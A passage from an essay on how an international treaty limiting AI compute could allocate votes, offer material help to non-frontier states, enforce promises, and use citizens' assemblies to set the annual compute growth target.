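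Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. If votes were allocated by compute, the United States could decide alone. If they were allocated by population, the United States would have 4%, China 17% and India 18%. Averaging the two shares would give the United States about 40% and China 16%. If any change then required a two-thirds majority, the United States could block changes by itself but China could not, so China would presumably refuse to join.

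A double majority, like the one for Montreal adjustments, avoids merging the two measures. The European Union passes most laws with the support of 55% of its member governments, provided they represent at least 65% of its people. If a compute treaty required separate majorities of all members and of those with frontier developers, and only the United States and China were in the second group, each would have a veto. The rest of the world acting together would also have a veto, which the MIRI draft does not give it.

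Countries that gain little from a vote may prefer material help. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to safer chemicals, and both joined within about two years. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. Frontier states could offer similar help by selling other members access to their best models at cost, or by reserving computing time for those members' hospitals and universities.

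Such promises need to be enforceable. COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines with poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply. A compute treaty could suspend the frontier states' next increase in g until they provided the access they had promised.

Citizens' assemblies would let ordinary people study the question before answering it. This may appeal to people who have little faith in politicians. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% of a worldwide sample said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Irish politicians had avoided the subject of abortion for years when, in 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence on it. 64% of the assembly's members voted to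 allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

An assembly has less influence when politicians can ignore it. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens proposed 149 climate measures, including lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. President Macron, who had convened the assembly, rejected the new limit. An assembly on AI would also be too slow to choose g every year. It could instead recommend the goal for effective compute every five years, and the law could require legislators to vote publicly on its recommendation.
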